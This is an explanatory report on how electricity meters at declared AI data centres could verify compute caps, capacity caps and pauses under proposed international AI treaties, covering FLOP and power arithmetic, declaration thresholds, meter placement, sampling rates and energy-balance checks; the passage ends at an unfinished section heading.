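# Electricity metering of declared data centres in proposed international AI agreements

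## Declared data centres, electricity meters and compute limits: the basics

Several proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit how much computation anyone may use to build new AI systems. A state that accepts such a limit will want to know whether its rivals comply. The computation happens in data centres that draw a lot of electricity, so one idea is to put a power meter on each large site and let a foreign government or an international body read it. The meter records the site's power use over time. What the foreign government or international body can infer from that record depends on what the agreement restricts and on its prior knowledge of the site's chips.

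*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification, the arms control term for such checks, as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. The working paper, written largely at the US research institute RAND, sorts verification methods into six groups. Power meters belong with the off-chip sensors, which are measuring devices separate from the chips and their software. Other methods range from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but they note that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

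A *declared facility* is a data centre whose location, chips and power supply a state has reported under an agreement. The *operator* is the company or state that runs the facility and must demonstrate compliance. The *verifier* is the foreign state or international body that checks compliance. An article in War on the Rocks, a US magazine on defence and foreign policy, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China in which the verifier is a technical secretariat that both countries govern. The secretariat compares reports of chip use with chip inventories and requests access to a site when it finds evidence of a possible breach.

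Metering declared data centres does not help find those a state keeps secret. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcement into preventing known chips from being used to break the rules, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. A meter on a declared site serves the first purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten also list power monitoring as a way to find hidden sites, but by this they mean searching utility records for large, steady loads, not metering declared sites. They expect this search to work poorly for small sites, and they consider finding hidden chips the part of enforcement most likely to fail as violations require less computation.

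### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses AI chips, which are processors designed to do large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Operators mount several chips in a server with ordinary processors and memory, stack the servers in racks, and join the racks with a fast network so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The rest of the site holds transformers, power converters and backup supplies to power this equipment, and pumps, fans and chillers to cool it.

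Data centres with more chips need more cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the facility itself fits on about 2,000 square metres. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with cooling units much like those on an ordinary commercial building. Operators use chips of very different speeds, so researchers often convert a site's hardware into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed.

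Operators use the chips mainly for training and inference. In *training*, the chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A language model acquires its basic abilities in pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, and developers then refine it in shorter stages of post-training. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification points out that most chips that can do inference can also train. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to more powerful AI.) So when a state says that it uses a site only for inference, a count of the chips cannot show whether this is true.

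The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one operation on numbers with a fractional part. For an ordinary language model there is a simple estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

A token is a word or piece of a word. Passing one token through the model, called the forward pass, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

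A count of operations is practical for a treaty because it does not depend on the size of the site. Half as many chips would take twice as long to perform the same number of operations. The count also roughly tracks capability, which is what regulators care about. The most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs, and MIRI treats training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. The imperfection becomes serious over several years, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. A limit that nobody breaks can then permit a system that it was meant to prevent. Better metering would not solve this, and the parties would have to lower the limit.

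FLOP, an amount of work, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, a speed measured in operations per second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training.

### Watts, joules and a 10 MW example

Electricity has the same pair of quantities. *Power*, in watts, is the rate at which a site uses energy at a given moment. *Energy*, in joules, is the total over a period: one watt for one second is one joule. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, a thousand watts for an hour, which equals 3.6 million joules. If P(t) is the power at time t, the energy used is the area under the power curve,

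E = ∫ P(t) dt

and a meter that records power at short intervals gives both.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) continuously, or one kilowatt per chip. The site uses 240 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a day and 7,200 MWh in thirty days. If all the chips ran at top speed at once, they would perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The site is large enough to matter under most proposals, since Baker and colleagues say verification should cover computing on the scale of thousands of chips working for several months.

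Only part of the 10 MW goes into computation. Nvidia rates the highest-power version of its H100 at up to 700 watts, so even by the simplest calculation about 300 watts of each kilowatt go elsewhere. Some of that power runs the servers' other processors, memory, network equipment and fans. The building also needs power for chillers, pumps and lighting, and some is lost when transformers and converters change the voltage. *Facility overhead* here means all the power that doesn't go to the chips' computation. A meter at the site's grid connection records the chips' power and the overhead together, so someone has to separate them afterwards or install more meters closer to the chips.

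In this example, Koopmanschap and Barten give 10 MW as both the heat that the cooling plant must remove and the draw of the whole facility. Strictly, these cannot be equal, because the cooling plant also uses electricity. If the servers draw 10 MW and the rest of the building adds a fifth, the meter at the grid connection reads 12 MW. The difference hardly matters for a rough estimate of scale, but it matters a good deal to a verifier who reads 12 MW and must decide whether the site holds 10,000 chips with ordinary cooling or 12,000 with very efficient cooling.

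A steady 10 MW load does not identify an AI data centre either. The same paper cites an official US count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some far larger than 10 MW, and names smelters, paper mills and chemical plants as other customers with continuous loads. This is one reason metering goes together with declaration. The operator first states which chips are on the site and what supplies their power, and the verifier then compares the meter readings with that statement.

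### Capacity caps, compute caps and pauses

A *capacity cap* limits how much AI hardware a site or a state may have or run. Drafters can express it as a number of chips or as a computing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical thresholds in four proposals, two of which would prohibit computing above a set speed. The lower of those two limits, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, is almost exactly the speed of the example site at full capacity. To check a capacity cap, a verifier would look mainly at the highest power the site draws. If the operator has declared 10,000 chips and 10 MW, and the meter one day records 15 MW, the operator would need to explain the difference. A low reading is less informative because the meter can't detect chips that are switched off, so an agreement that limits how many chips a state may own also needs someone to count them.

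A *compute cap* limits total operations, either for one training run or within a period such as a year. Peak power barely helps to verify compliance, because operations accumulate even when power stays constant. The strict ceilings on a training run in the four proposals lie between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If the example site trains one model at 40% of its top speed, a plausible figure for a large run, it passes 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, 10²⁵ in about a month and 10²⁷ in about eight years, and the meter could show 10 MW throughout. The verifier therefore has to add up kilowatt-hours and convert them into operations using the energy per operation (the joules a chip uses for each one), which varies with what the chip is doing. A site that always stays within a capacity cap can still break a compute cap if it runs for long enough.

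The hypothetical US-Chinese agreement in War on the Rocks uses the same quantity in a milder rule. Either country may train models of any size if it declares in advance every run above a set amount of computation and lets the other side monitor it. This gives each country warning of the other's large runs. The meter's role changes little, since the verifier must still estimate whether a site performed more operations than its declarations account for.

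A *pause* is an agreed halt, either to all use of the chips or only to training. If all use stops, the meter reading should fall to what the building needs with its servers off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a control regime in which hardware is switched off wherever other checks cannot give enough assurance, and the verifier continuously confirms that it stays off. If only training stops, the data centre may remain as busy as before, serving users with existing models, so its power draw and energy use would stay high. The verifier would have to know what permitted work looks like at that site and look for differences in the pattern of readings over time. MIRI lists power draw and the volume of data passing between chips among several external signals that might help to tell workloads apart. It also warns that such indirect methods are hard to make reliable against an operator trying to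 defeat them.

A month of readings from a data centre's electricity meter could let a verifier judge confidently whether the site had fully shut down, but leave them quite unsure whether it had complied with a ban on training.

### The position in late 2026

Senior figures in the industry now call for slower development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading US developer, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at the company continued. It also reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible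 limits on how far AI may surpass humans.

Neither proposal is a pause in the sense above. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", a view that Eli Lifland quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, restraint by one country will not be enough. His preferred course would need verification much sooner than Amodei's. A power meter might well fail to detect a delay like Anthropic's, because a company can postpone one training run and use the chips for other work.

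Diplomacy between the US and China has so far dealt with other subjects. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to Bessent, when the presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance even with that agreement (TechRadar, *Trump and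 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

In the United States, the Trump administration has a voluntary accord with the large AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim to have board committees review compliance by the end of January. None of the reported milestones involves measuring electricity. As of early December 2026, no agreement in force appears to require power meters on AI data centres to limit AI. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) profiles engineers who were still working in August on the technology that could make a slowdown possible.

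## What proposed agreements say about power monitoring

No agreement in force requires power meters, so the details have to come from researchers' proposals. Most of these mention electricity, but for two very different purposes that often share the name "power monitoring" or "energy monitoring".

Power monitoring can mean searching grid data or utility records for undeclared sites, or metering a declared one. The search covers a whole country and produces a list of addresses to visit. Metering produces a continuous record of one site's power use, from which the verifier tries to judge what the chips are doing. Several proposals include only one of the two.

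### Searching for undeclared sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs. It classes five of them, including energy monitoring, as national technical means, an arms control term for methods a state can use without the other side's permission. The monitoring state would either obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. The paper gives the FLOP in a training run and the computing capacity of a site as examples of what an agreement might restrict, but gives no figure for either.

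Wasil and colleagues argue that a verifier who can measure the energy reaching a data centre with reasonable accuracy can estimate how many operations the site has performed, and so judge whether it is too large. Judging size, however, would require measuring peak power rather than total energy. They acknowledge that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the official growth figures were too high.

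In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), four researchers at MIRI, present a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty would stop states from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They use power data both to monitor declared data centres and to search for undeclared ones, and cover the search in an appendix on locating chips. They note that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and that the transmission lines feeding it are visible in satellite images. By the tenth day of the agreement, foreign verifiers would be investigating every site with unusually high power consumption, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants. Scher and colleagues also expect states to share electricity data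 more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

They rate each search method at six cluster sizes. For a foreign verifier, they rate power monitoring as very useful at 100,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, and not useful at 1,000 or fewer. For a government searching its own territory, they rate it as only somewhat useful, even at the largest sizes, because such a government can demand sales records and order owners to report their chips, so it needs electricity data less.

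Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They judge that a search of power records works at 100,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide the site, works partly at 10,000 and 1,000, and fails at 100. If a state actively hides the site, the search works only partly at 100,000 and fails at 10,000 and below. They also point out that the search depends on utilities' cooperation, which conflicts with Wasil and colleagues' idea of a method that needs no permission. Without the utilities' consent, a verifier would have to rely on espionage. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right, a search of power records cannot support a strict treaty on its own, because a hidden site with 10,000 chips could break the limits in the MIRI draft within days.

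### Meters at declared sites

The draft treaty has a low threshold for declaring chips. Article II defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, if the chips share a building, a fast network or a job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At one kilowatt per chip, 16 H100s draw about 16 kilowatts.

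Under Article V, states must house every covered cluster in a declared facility and send a register of them to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's verifier, within 120 days. The United States and China oversee this body, and each can veto its decisions. The register gives the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, along with the network connections between them. States must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The register does not include the site's power supply, so a verifier would have meter readings but no declared figure to compare them with. The proposed agreement leaves many details to later annexes, and the power supply would be easy to add there.

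Article V's timetable looks optimistic. It gives states 120 days to find and register all covered clusters, while the appendix on locating chips allows two years to find those with between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The first registers would probably be incomplete even if every government acted in good faith.

The draft sets three limits on training:

- Above 10²² FLOP, the "Monitored Threshold", a state must report a run before it starts and supply the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
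- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of a model that existed before the agreement is illegal.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Strict Threshold", all training is illegal unless the Technical Body grants an exception, for instance for medical technology.

Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses that need more study. The Strict Threshold is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit to fit the other thresholds. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit calculations at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster small enough to escape declaration is therefore too slow to be much use for illegal training.

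On the same assumptions, a site with 10,000 H100s reaches the Strict Threshold in 1.2 days, or about 0.3 per cent of a year. A check based on annual electricity use would need a margin of error smaller than that to detect that use.

Article VII deals with how the chips are used. Parties accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at declared clusters. The Technical Body chooses the methods, and the article lists six possibilities:

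- inspectors on the site;
- tamper-proof cameras;
- "measurements of power, thermal, and networking characteristics";
- mechanisms built into the chips or added to them, including ones that can disable the chips remotely;
- the operator's own declarations of what the chips are doing;
- re-execution of declared work.

The power meter is one part of one optional method, and the Technical Body could decide to do without it. Article VII does not specify where the meter goes, how often it takes a reading or who owns it. The parties do the monitoring and the Technical Body coordinates them, while the United States and China pursue their own verification in parallel. The monitoring is meant to ensure that nobody uses the chips for prohibited work, above all large-scale training. Koopmanschap and Barten's control regime also takes from Article VII its rule that, where other methods fall short, the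 hardware "must be powered off, and its non-operation continually verified".

In the commentary, Scher and colleagues expect little from outside measurements alone. They compare such measurements with the monitoring of former missile factories under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving a site but could not enter it. Power draw, heat and network traffic could likewise give "some clues about operations" at a data centre. Reasonable assurance would probably require a combination of the listed methods. Meters might matter most at military and intelligence sites, because the article allows more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities.

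Baker and colleagues describe a more specific use for power meters. They divide verification into checking declared uses of AI chips, making sure that declarations account for all the use of known AI data centres, and ruling out hidden sites. At known data centres, the verifier uses power meters to estimate how much computation took place and compares the estimate with the declared total. They discuss large-scale computing in general and don't propose a specific limit for a treaty. They want both sides to vet the sensors thoroughly and restrict what the devices can record. They also list remaining work, including designing or finding suitable sensors and learning to predict how much power a given job should draw on a given set of machines.

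In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) share MIRI's doubts about telling workloads apart by their power draw. They think it might become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code, because the verifier could then collect power readings from workloads it had identified with certainty. They see more promise in limiting the rate at which data can pass between groups of chips, so that the chips can serve users but can't train efficiently together. They also consider thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents for deciding which sites an agreement should cover, and conclude that nobody can yet settle the question.

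### Eight proposals compared

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by purpose, which shows how common each use of power data is. Five of the eight list power consumption monitoring as a way to find hidden capacity, and four list off-chip checks at monitored sites.

Three proposals use power data both to search for hidden sites and for off-chip checks: the draft treaty, Scher and Thiergart's study, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford. Harack and colleagues combine these uses with inspectors, cameras and a register of chip locations, but set no numerical threshold. Wasil and colleagues use power data only to search for hidden sites, as do Miotti and colleagues, whose *A Narrow Path* (2025) would license large-scale computing. Baker and colleagues use it only for off-chip checks. Two other proposals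 use it for neither purpose.

These counts probably overstate the support for metering. "Off-chip" also covers devices that intercept data on the network between chips, so a proposal can belong to that group without depending on a power meter. Aaron Scher is the first author of two of the eight proposals, so they are not eight independent opinions. A mark in the comparison means only that a proposal includes a measure, not that its authors consider it effective. Scher and Thiergart, for example, count as supporters of both uses of power data, although they have serious doubts about both.

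There is more agreement about registers. Seven of the eight proposals include a register of where chips are.

### Megawatts or chips: what should trigger a declaration?

None of the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected is in watts. Three of the proposals (the draft treaty, *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's 2025 *Keep the Future Human*) require licensing or monitoring of computing hardware above a set size. The table converts these sizes to power, assuming one kilowatt per H100. It also includes a 5 MW rule, which Scher and Thiergart use as an example of the approach they reject.

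| Rule | Oversight begins above | H100s | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 16 kW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 100 kW |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| Example of a megawatt rule | 5 MW | 5,000 | 5 MW |

A rule by megawatts would make states declare every data centre above a certain power, whatever is inside. A rule by chips would make them declare only sites with AI hardware. Scher and Thiergart argue for chips, and the core of their case has four premises:

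1. A 5 MW rule would cover hundreds or thousands of data centres, too many to inspect easily.
2. Some of these sites are secret, such as those that run a government's classified networks, and states will resist inspections there.
3. Most of the sites have no AI chips. More than 80% of data-centre power goes to other uses, according to a 2024 figure from the bank Goldman Sachs.
4. Inspectors who did get in would only want to know whether the site has AI chips and what those chips are doing.

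If all this is right, a state might as well declare its chips and leave the other data centres alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. This is probably an undercount, and a 5 MW threshold would include more. Monitoring a few hundred large sites would be a big job for a new inspectorate, but not an unprecedented one. Scher and colleagues mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

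Secrecy is a problem for a rule based on chips as well as for one based on power. The draft treaty covers any cluster above the limit whose chips could be configured for AI, and Scher and colleagues give "every supercomputer" as an example. They acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may own such machines for purposes unrelated to AI and may want no monitoring at all. A chip rule would exempt a classified site full of ordinary servers but would still cover a weapons laboratory's supercomputer, where a state is likely to object at least as strongly to inspections.

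The 80% figure is two years old, and AI hardware has multiplied since. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. At one kilowatt each, these would draw about 20 gigawatts if they all ran at once. For that to be less than 20% of the power used by the world's data centres, the total would have to exceed 100 gigawatts, or nearly 900 terawatt-hours a year, which is roughly a fifth of US electricity generation. In practice the AI chips draw less, because some are idle, not yet installed or use less power than an H100. Even if they average half as much, the total would have to exceed 50 gigawatts. This rough calculation doesn't refute the 80% figure, but the share should be measured again before anyone uses it to argue for a treaty.

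The argument also depends on the share of sites that have AI chips, whereas Goldman Sachs estimated AI's share of data-centre power. If AI used half of all data-centre power but a few dozen very large sites accounted for most of that use, the great majority of sites above 5 MW would still have no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart's premise could therefore be true even if their number is out of date, but for the same reason the number was always weak evidence for it.

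Someone who prefers a megawatt threshold would dispute the fourth premise. An inspector cannot know that a 50 MW data centre has no AI chips without looking inside, and a rule based on chips relies on the state to admit that it has them. A megawatt rule requires the state to declare the building in either case, which gives the verifier grounds to ask what is inside. Power is also easier to define than an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States had to revise its export-control definition of advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that there is no clear line between AI chips and others. The capacity of a power connection does not depend on how the chips are classified, and a utility has a record of it.

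Power thresholds work poorly for small sites, however. A 5 MW site can hold roughly 5,000 H100s, which on the draft treaty's assumptions would reach the Strict Threshold in a little over two days. A 5 MW declaration threshold would therefore miss many sites that could break the treaty within a week. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, the same site would need more than six years, and a 5 MW threshold might be good enough, at least for sites working alone. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites can train a model together, as they already did for Google's Gemini, and so worry about clusters as small as 5,000 chips. Lowering the power threshold soon becomes impractical. The 2023 estimate is that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 100 kilowatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that millions of American businesses use electricity in a range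 where such a load would not stand out.

A fixed megawatt threshold also permits more computation every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips get from each watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site that stays just under 5 MW could have ten times the computing speed after five years of upgrades. More efficient chips do not loosen a threshold set in H100-equivalents in this way, although better algorithms weaken both kinds of threshold.

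A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide one if it had the chips. Fewer than 20 factories can make those chips, so tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than looking for buildings. This is a persuasive argument for tracking chips to deal with hidden sites, but it isn't a reason to think a megawatt rule is useless for sites that nobody could hide. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data centre construction, with more weight on chips when the parties are rivals.

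The two rules could be combined. The chips at a site would determine whether a state must register it and open it to continuous monitoring, and the verifier could visit any other data centre above a high power threshold to confirm that it has no AI hardware. This would keep meters out of most ordinary data centres without relying on the state's word about the largest ones.

### The hardwired pause

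A more recent plan is meant to make the activity inside a data centre matter less. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus, a US science magazine. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training. The pause might last ten years, and the plan assumes that the United States and China both want it, provided each can verify that the other is complying.

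The hardwired pause relies mainly on control of the chip supply. In an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Mint, three of the researchers call for a census of existing chips, strict monitoring of chip factories, and controls on the sale of chips and the machines that make them. Neither the article nor the interview mentions electricity meters, so the plan as publicly presented does not depend on them.

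Meters might help during the transition. Chips that can train will remain in use for years while the replacements arrive, and somebody has to check that they aren't training. Fithian told Nautilus that researchers have done a lot of work on tools for this, but that the tools will probably take some time to become reliable. He is reassured that a violation would have to be large to matter. Training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, and a state would have to disguise that much activity as something else.

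At one kilowatt per chip, a training run on the scale of Astra would draw more than 100 MW for months. The MIRI draft treaty would also forbid much smaller runs, including one that 10,000 chips could finish in little more than a day. Enforcing it would therefore require a far more precise meter than detecting another run on Astra's scale.

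## Where the meter sits and how both sides could trust it

Where the meter sits affects how precisely a verifier can measure a site. A large data centre usually takes electricity from the grid at high voltage. A substation on or next to the site lowers the voltage, and the power flows through backup batteries to the data halls, racks, servers and finally the chips. Engineers could put a meter at any of these points. Metering closer to the chips includes less overhead but requires more meters and more access to the building.

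### From the grid connection to the chip

The utility already has a meter at the grid connection and bills the site from it. Billing meters usually record average power over 15, 30 or 60 minutes. They can't separate the chips' power use from the overhead, and they miss any power the site generates for itself. The grid connection is the least intrusive place to measure, because inspectors could take readings without going near the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible mechanisms, rates power monitoring as ready to use for coarse detection, partly because sites already meter their power.

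After the substation, some cables run to the data halls and others to the cooling plant. With a meter on each cable, the verifier can subtract most of the facility overhead instead of estimating it. A 10 MW site might have five to ten transformers at this point, so the number of meters is manageable. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre. Inspectors would have to enter the electrical rooms but not the halls.

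To measure power accurately, the meter needs an electrical connection to the supply as well as a clamp around the cable. The clamp measures only current, and power also depends on the voltage and on how closely voltage and current rise and fall together. If the verifier assumes a fixed voltage and the real one is 5% higher, the calculated power is about 5% too low.

The batteries come next, and they keep the servers running for a few minutes after a grid failure, until generators can start. A meter ahead of the batteries records the halls' demand plus charging and conversion losses, while one behind them records what the halls draw at that moment.

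To meter a site with 10,000 H100s at the racks, the verifier would need more than 600 meters. Such a site has 1,250 eight-chip servers, which fill a little over 300 racks at four to a rack, and each rack usually has two power feeds. Unlike the site's total, rack readings would show whether a few racks were behaving differently from the rest. They would also show how the operator divides its chips between jobs. Inspectors would have to work inside the halls.

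A probe on a single chip gives the most detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables supplying one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. Their software for sorting the recordings into training, inference and other work did almost as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second.

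More fundamentally, the probe cannot measure average power, because it responds only to changes in current. Ten thousand probes might help to identify the work on each chip, but their readings could not be added up to give the site's consumption. The probes would also be hard to install, because many chips in large clusters are modules that take power directly from the board beneath them, whereas the H200 in the experiment was a plug-in card with its own power cable. Baker and colleagues expect that precise measurement of individual chips may require redesigned servers, with a sensor between each chip and its power supply.

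| | Billing meter | Facility or rack meter | Chip probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | one every 15 to 60 minutes | 2 to 20 a second | up to 10 million a second |
| Readings per day | 24 to 96 | 172,800 to 1.7 million | up to 864 billion |
| Gives average power | yes | yes | no |
| Devices for 10,000 chips | one per grid feed | from a few to about 600 | 10,000 |

### How often the meter must take a reading

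A billing meter is fast enough to measure total energy, because it adds up all the electricity used between readings. But it can miss short peaks. If a site draws 15 MW for five minutes and 7.5 MW for the next ten, a 15-minute meter records only the average, 10 MW.

A verifier who wants to know what the chips are doing needs much faster readings. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, typically about once a second, and the site's power rises and falls in step. If each reading is an average over τ seconds, a swing that repeats f times a second appears in the record at only a fraction of its true size:

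|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging over half a second reduces a swing that repeats once a second to 64% of its size. Averaging over one second removes it completely, since every reading covers exactly one cycle. Averaging over 15 minutes leaves no more than 0.04% of any swing near that frequency.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated power data to work out a minimum specification of two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, their method detected only a third of the training runs instead of nearly all. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter lets fast fluctuations through. Many instruments filter these out to avoid distortion, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of training rhythms. The researchers have not yet tested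 any of this with a real meter at a multi-chip site.

A meter's accuracy is separate from how often it reports. A meter that always reads 3% high is no use for billing, but if it reports often enough, it can still show how power use changes during a training run. A billing meter that reports every 15 minutes can measure total energy very accurately but misses faster changes. A verifier who wants both total energy and the pattern over time should specify both accuracy and reporting frequency, or install two meters at the same point.

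### Every supply needs a meter

A grid meter measures the computing load only if all the power comes through it. Engineers design large data centres to keep running without grid power.

Many sites have a second grid connection, often from a different substation. If the verifier meters only one connection, the operator can lower the reading by drawing power through the other, and may do so for ordinary maintenance. On-site generators cause the same problem. Most sites have diesel generators for emergencies, and some use on-site generation as a main supply. For example, xAI, a US developer, ran gas turbines beside its Colossus data centre in Memphis because the grid could not yet deliver enough power.

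Inspectors could check a diesel generator's meter independently by comparing its readings with fuel deliveries and tank levels. A large diesel generator burns roughly 250 litres for each megawatt-hour, so supplying 10 MW for a day takes about 60,000 litres, or two full road tankers. For gas turbines, inspectors could meter the pipeline.

Batteries are different because they only move consumption from one time to another. If the example site's batteries can supply 10 MW for five minutes, they hold about 0.8 MWh. That is a third of what the site uses in a 15-minute billing interval, so a single interval's reading can be badly misleading, but it is only about 0.01% of what the site uses in a month. A verifier could almost ignore these batteries when checking an annual energy total, but they matter a lot when checking peak power or the second-by-second pattern.

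Kimpson, Baker and Graham note that storage between the chips and the meter could completely flatten the load the meter records. They did not model this case, so nobody knows how much partial smoothing by real equipment would weaken detection. An operator might also have a legitimate reason to install such storage, since grid companies dislike large loads that swing every second. The verifier can put a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself. Some servers have batteries inside the rack, in which case the meter would have to go there too.

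A data centre with two grid feeds, generators and batteries may also have no single point from which an operator can cut power to all the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort partly on the grounds that such a point exists. Without one, the parties would have to list every switch that must be open, and meter or seal each one.

### The energy balance

If the verifier has covered every supply, the readings must satisfy a simple equation. Over any period,

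E_grid + E_gen + E_bat = E_IT + E_cool + E_other + E_loss

Here E_grid is the energy from all grid feeds, E_gen is the output of all on-site generators, and E_bat is the net energy the batteries release, which is negative while they charge. The terms on the right are the energy used by the racks, by cooling and by the rest of the building, and the losses in transformers, cables and converters.

Suppose that in one hour the example site takes 5.6 MWh from one grid feed and 3.5 MWh from the other. Its generators produce 1.0 MWh during a test and its batteries absorb 0.1 MWh, so the total supply is 10.0 MWh. Meters on the loads record 8.2 MWh at the racks, 1.3 MWh for cooling and 0.1 MWh for everything else. The remaining 0.4 MWh is a plausible loss for equipment of this size. A verifier with a meter on the first grid feed alone would have recorded 5.6 MWh and missed 44% of the supply.

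If the remainder were 0.9 MWh, about 500 kW would be going to an unmetered load, enough to run 500 chips. If the metered loads exceeded the metered supplies, the site would have to have an unmetered source. All the meters need synchronised clocks for this comparison to work over short periods.

The balance has one serious gap. It still holds if a load and its supply are both unmetered. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. They also suggest checking the readings against the site's cooling equipment and heat emissions.

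The heat check is attractive because almost all the electricity that enters a data centre ends up as heat, whatever its source. In a water-cooled building, the verifier can calculate the heat from the flow of water and its rise in temperature. Removing 10 MW of heat with a 10°C rise takes about 240 litres of water a second. A heat meter accurate to 3% would have an error of 300 kW at that load, so it could reveal only a large hidden supply. Heat from air-cooled buildings would be harder to measure.

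### What revenue-grade accuracy means at 10 MW

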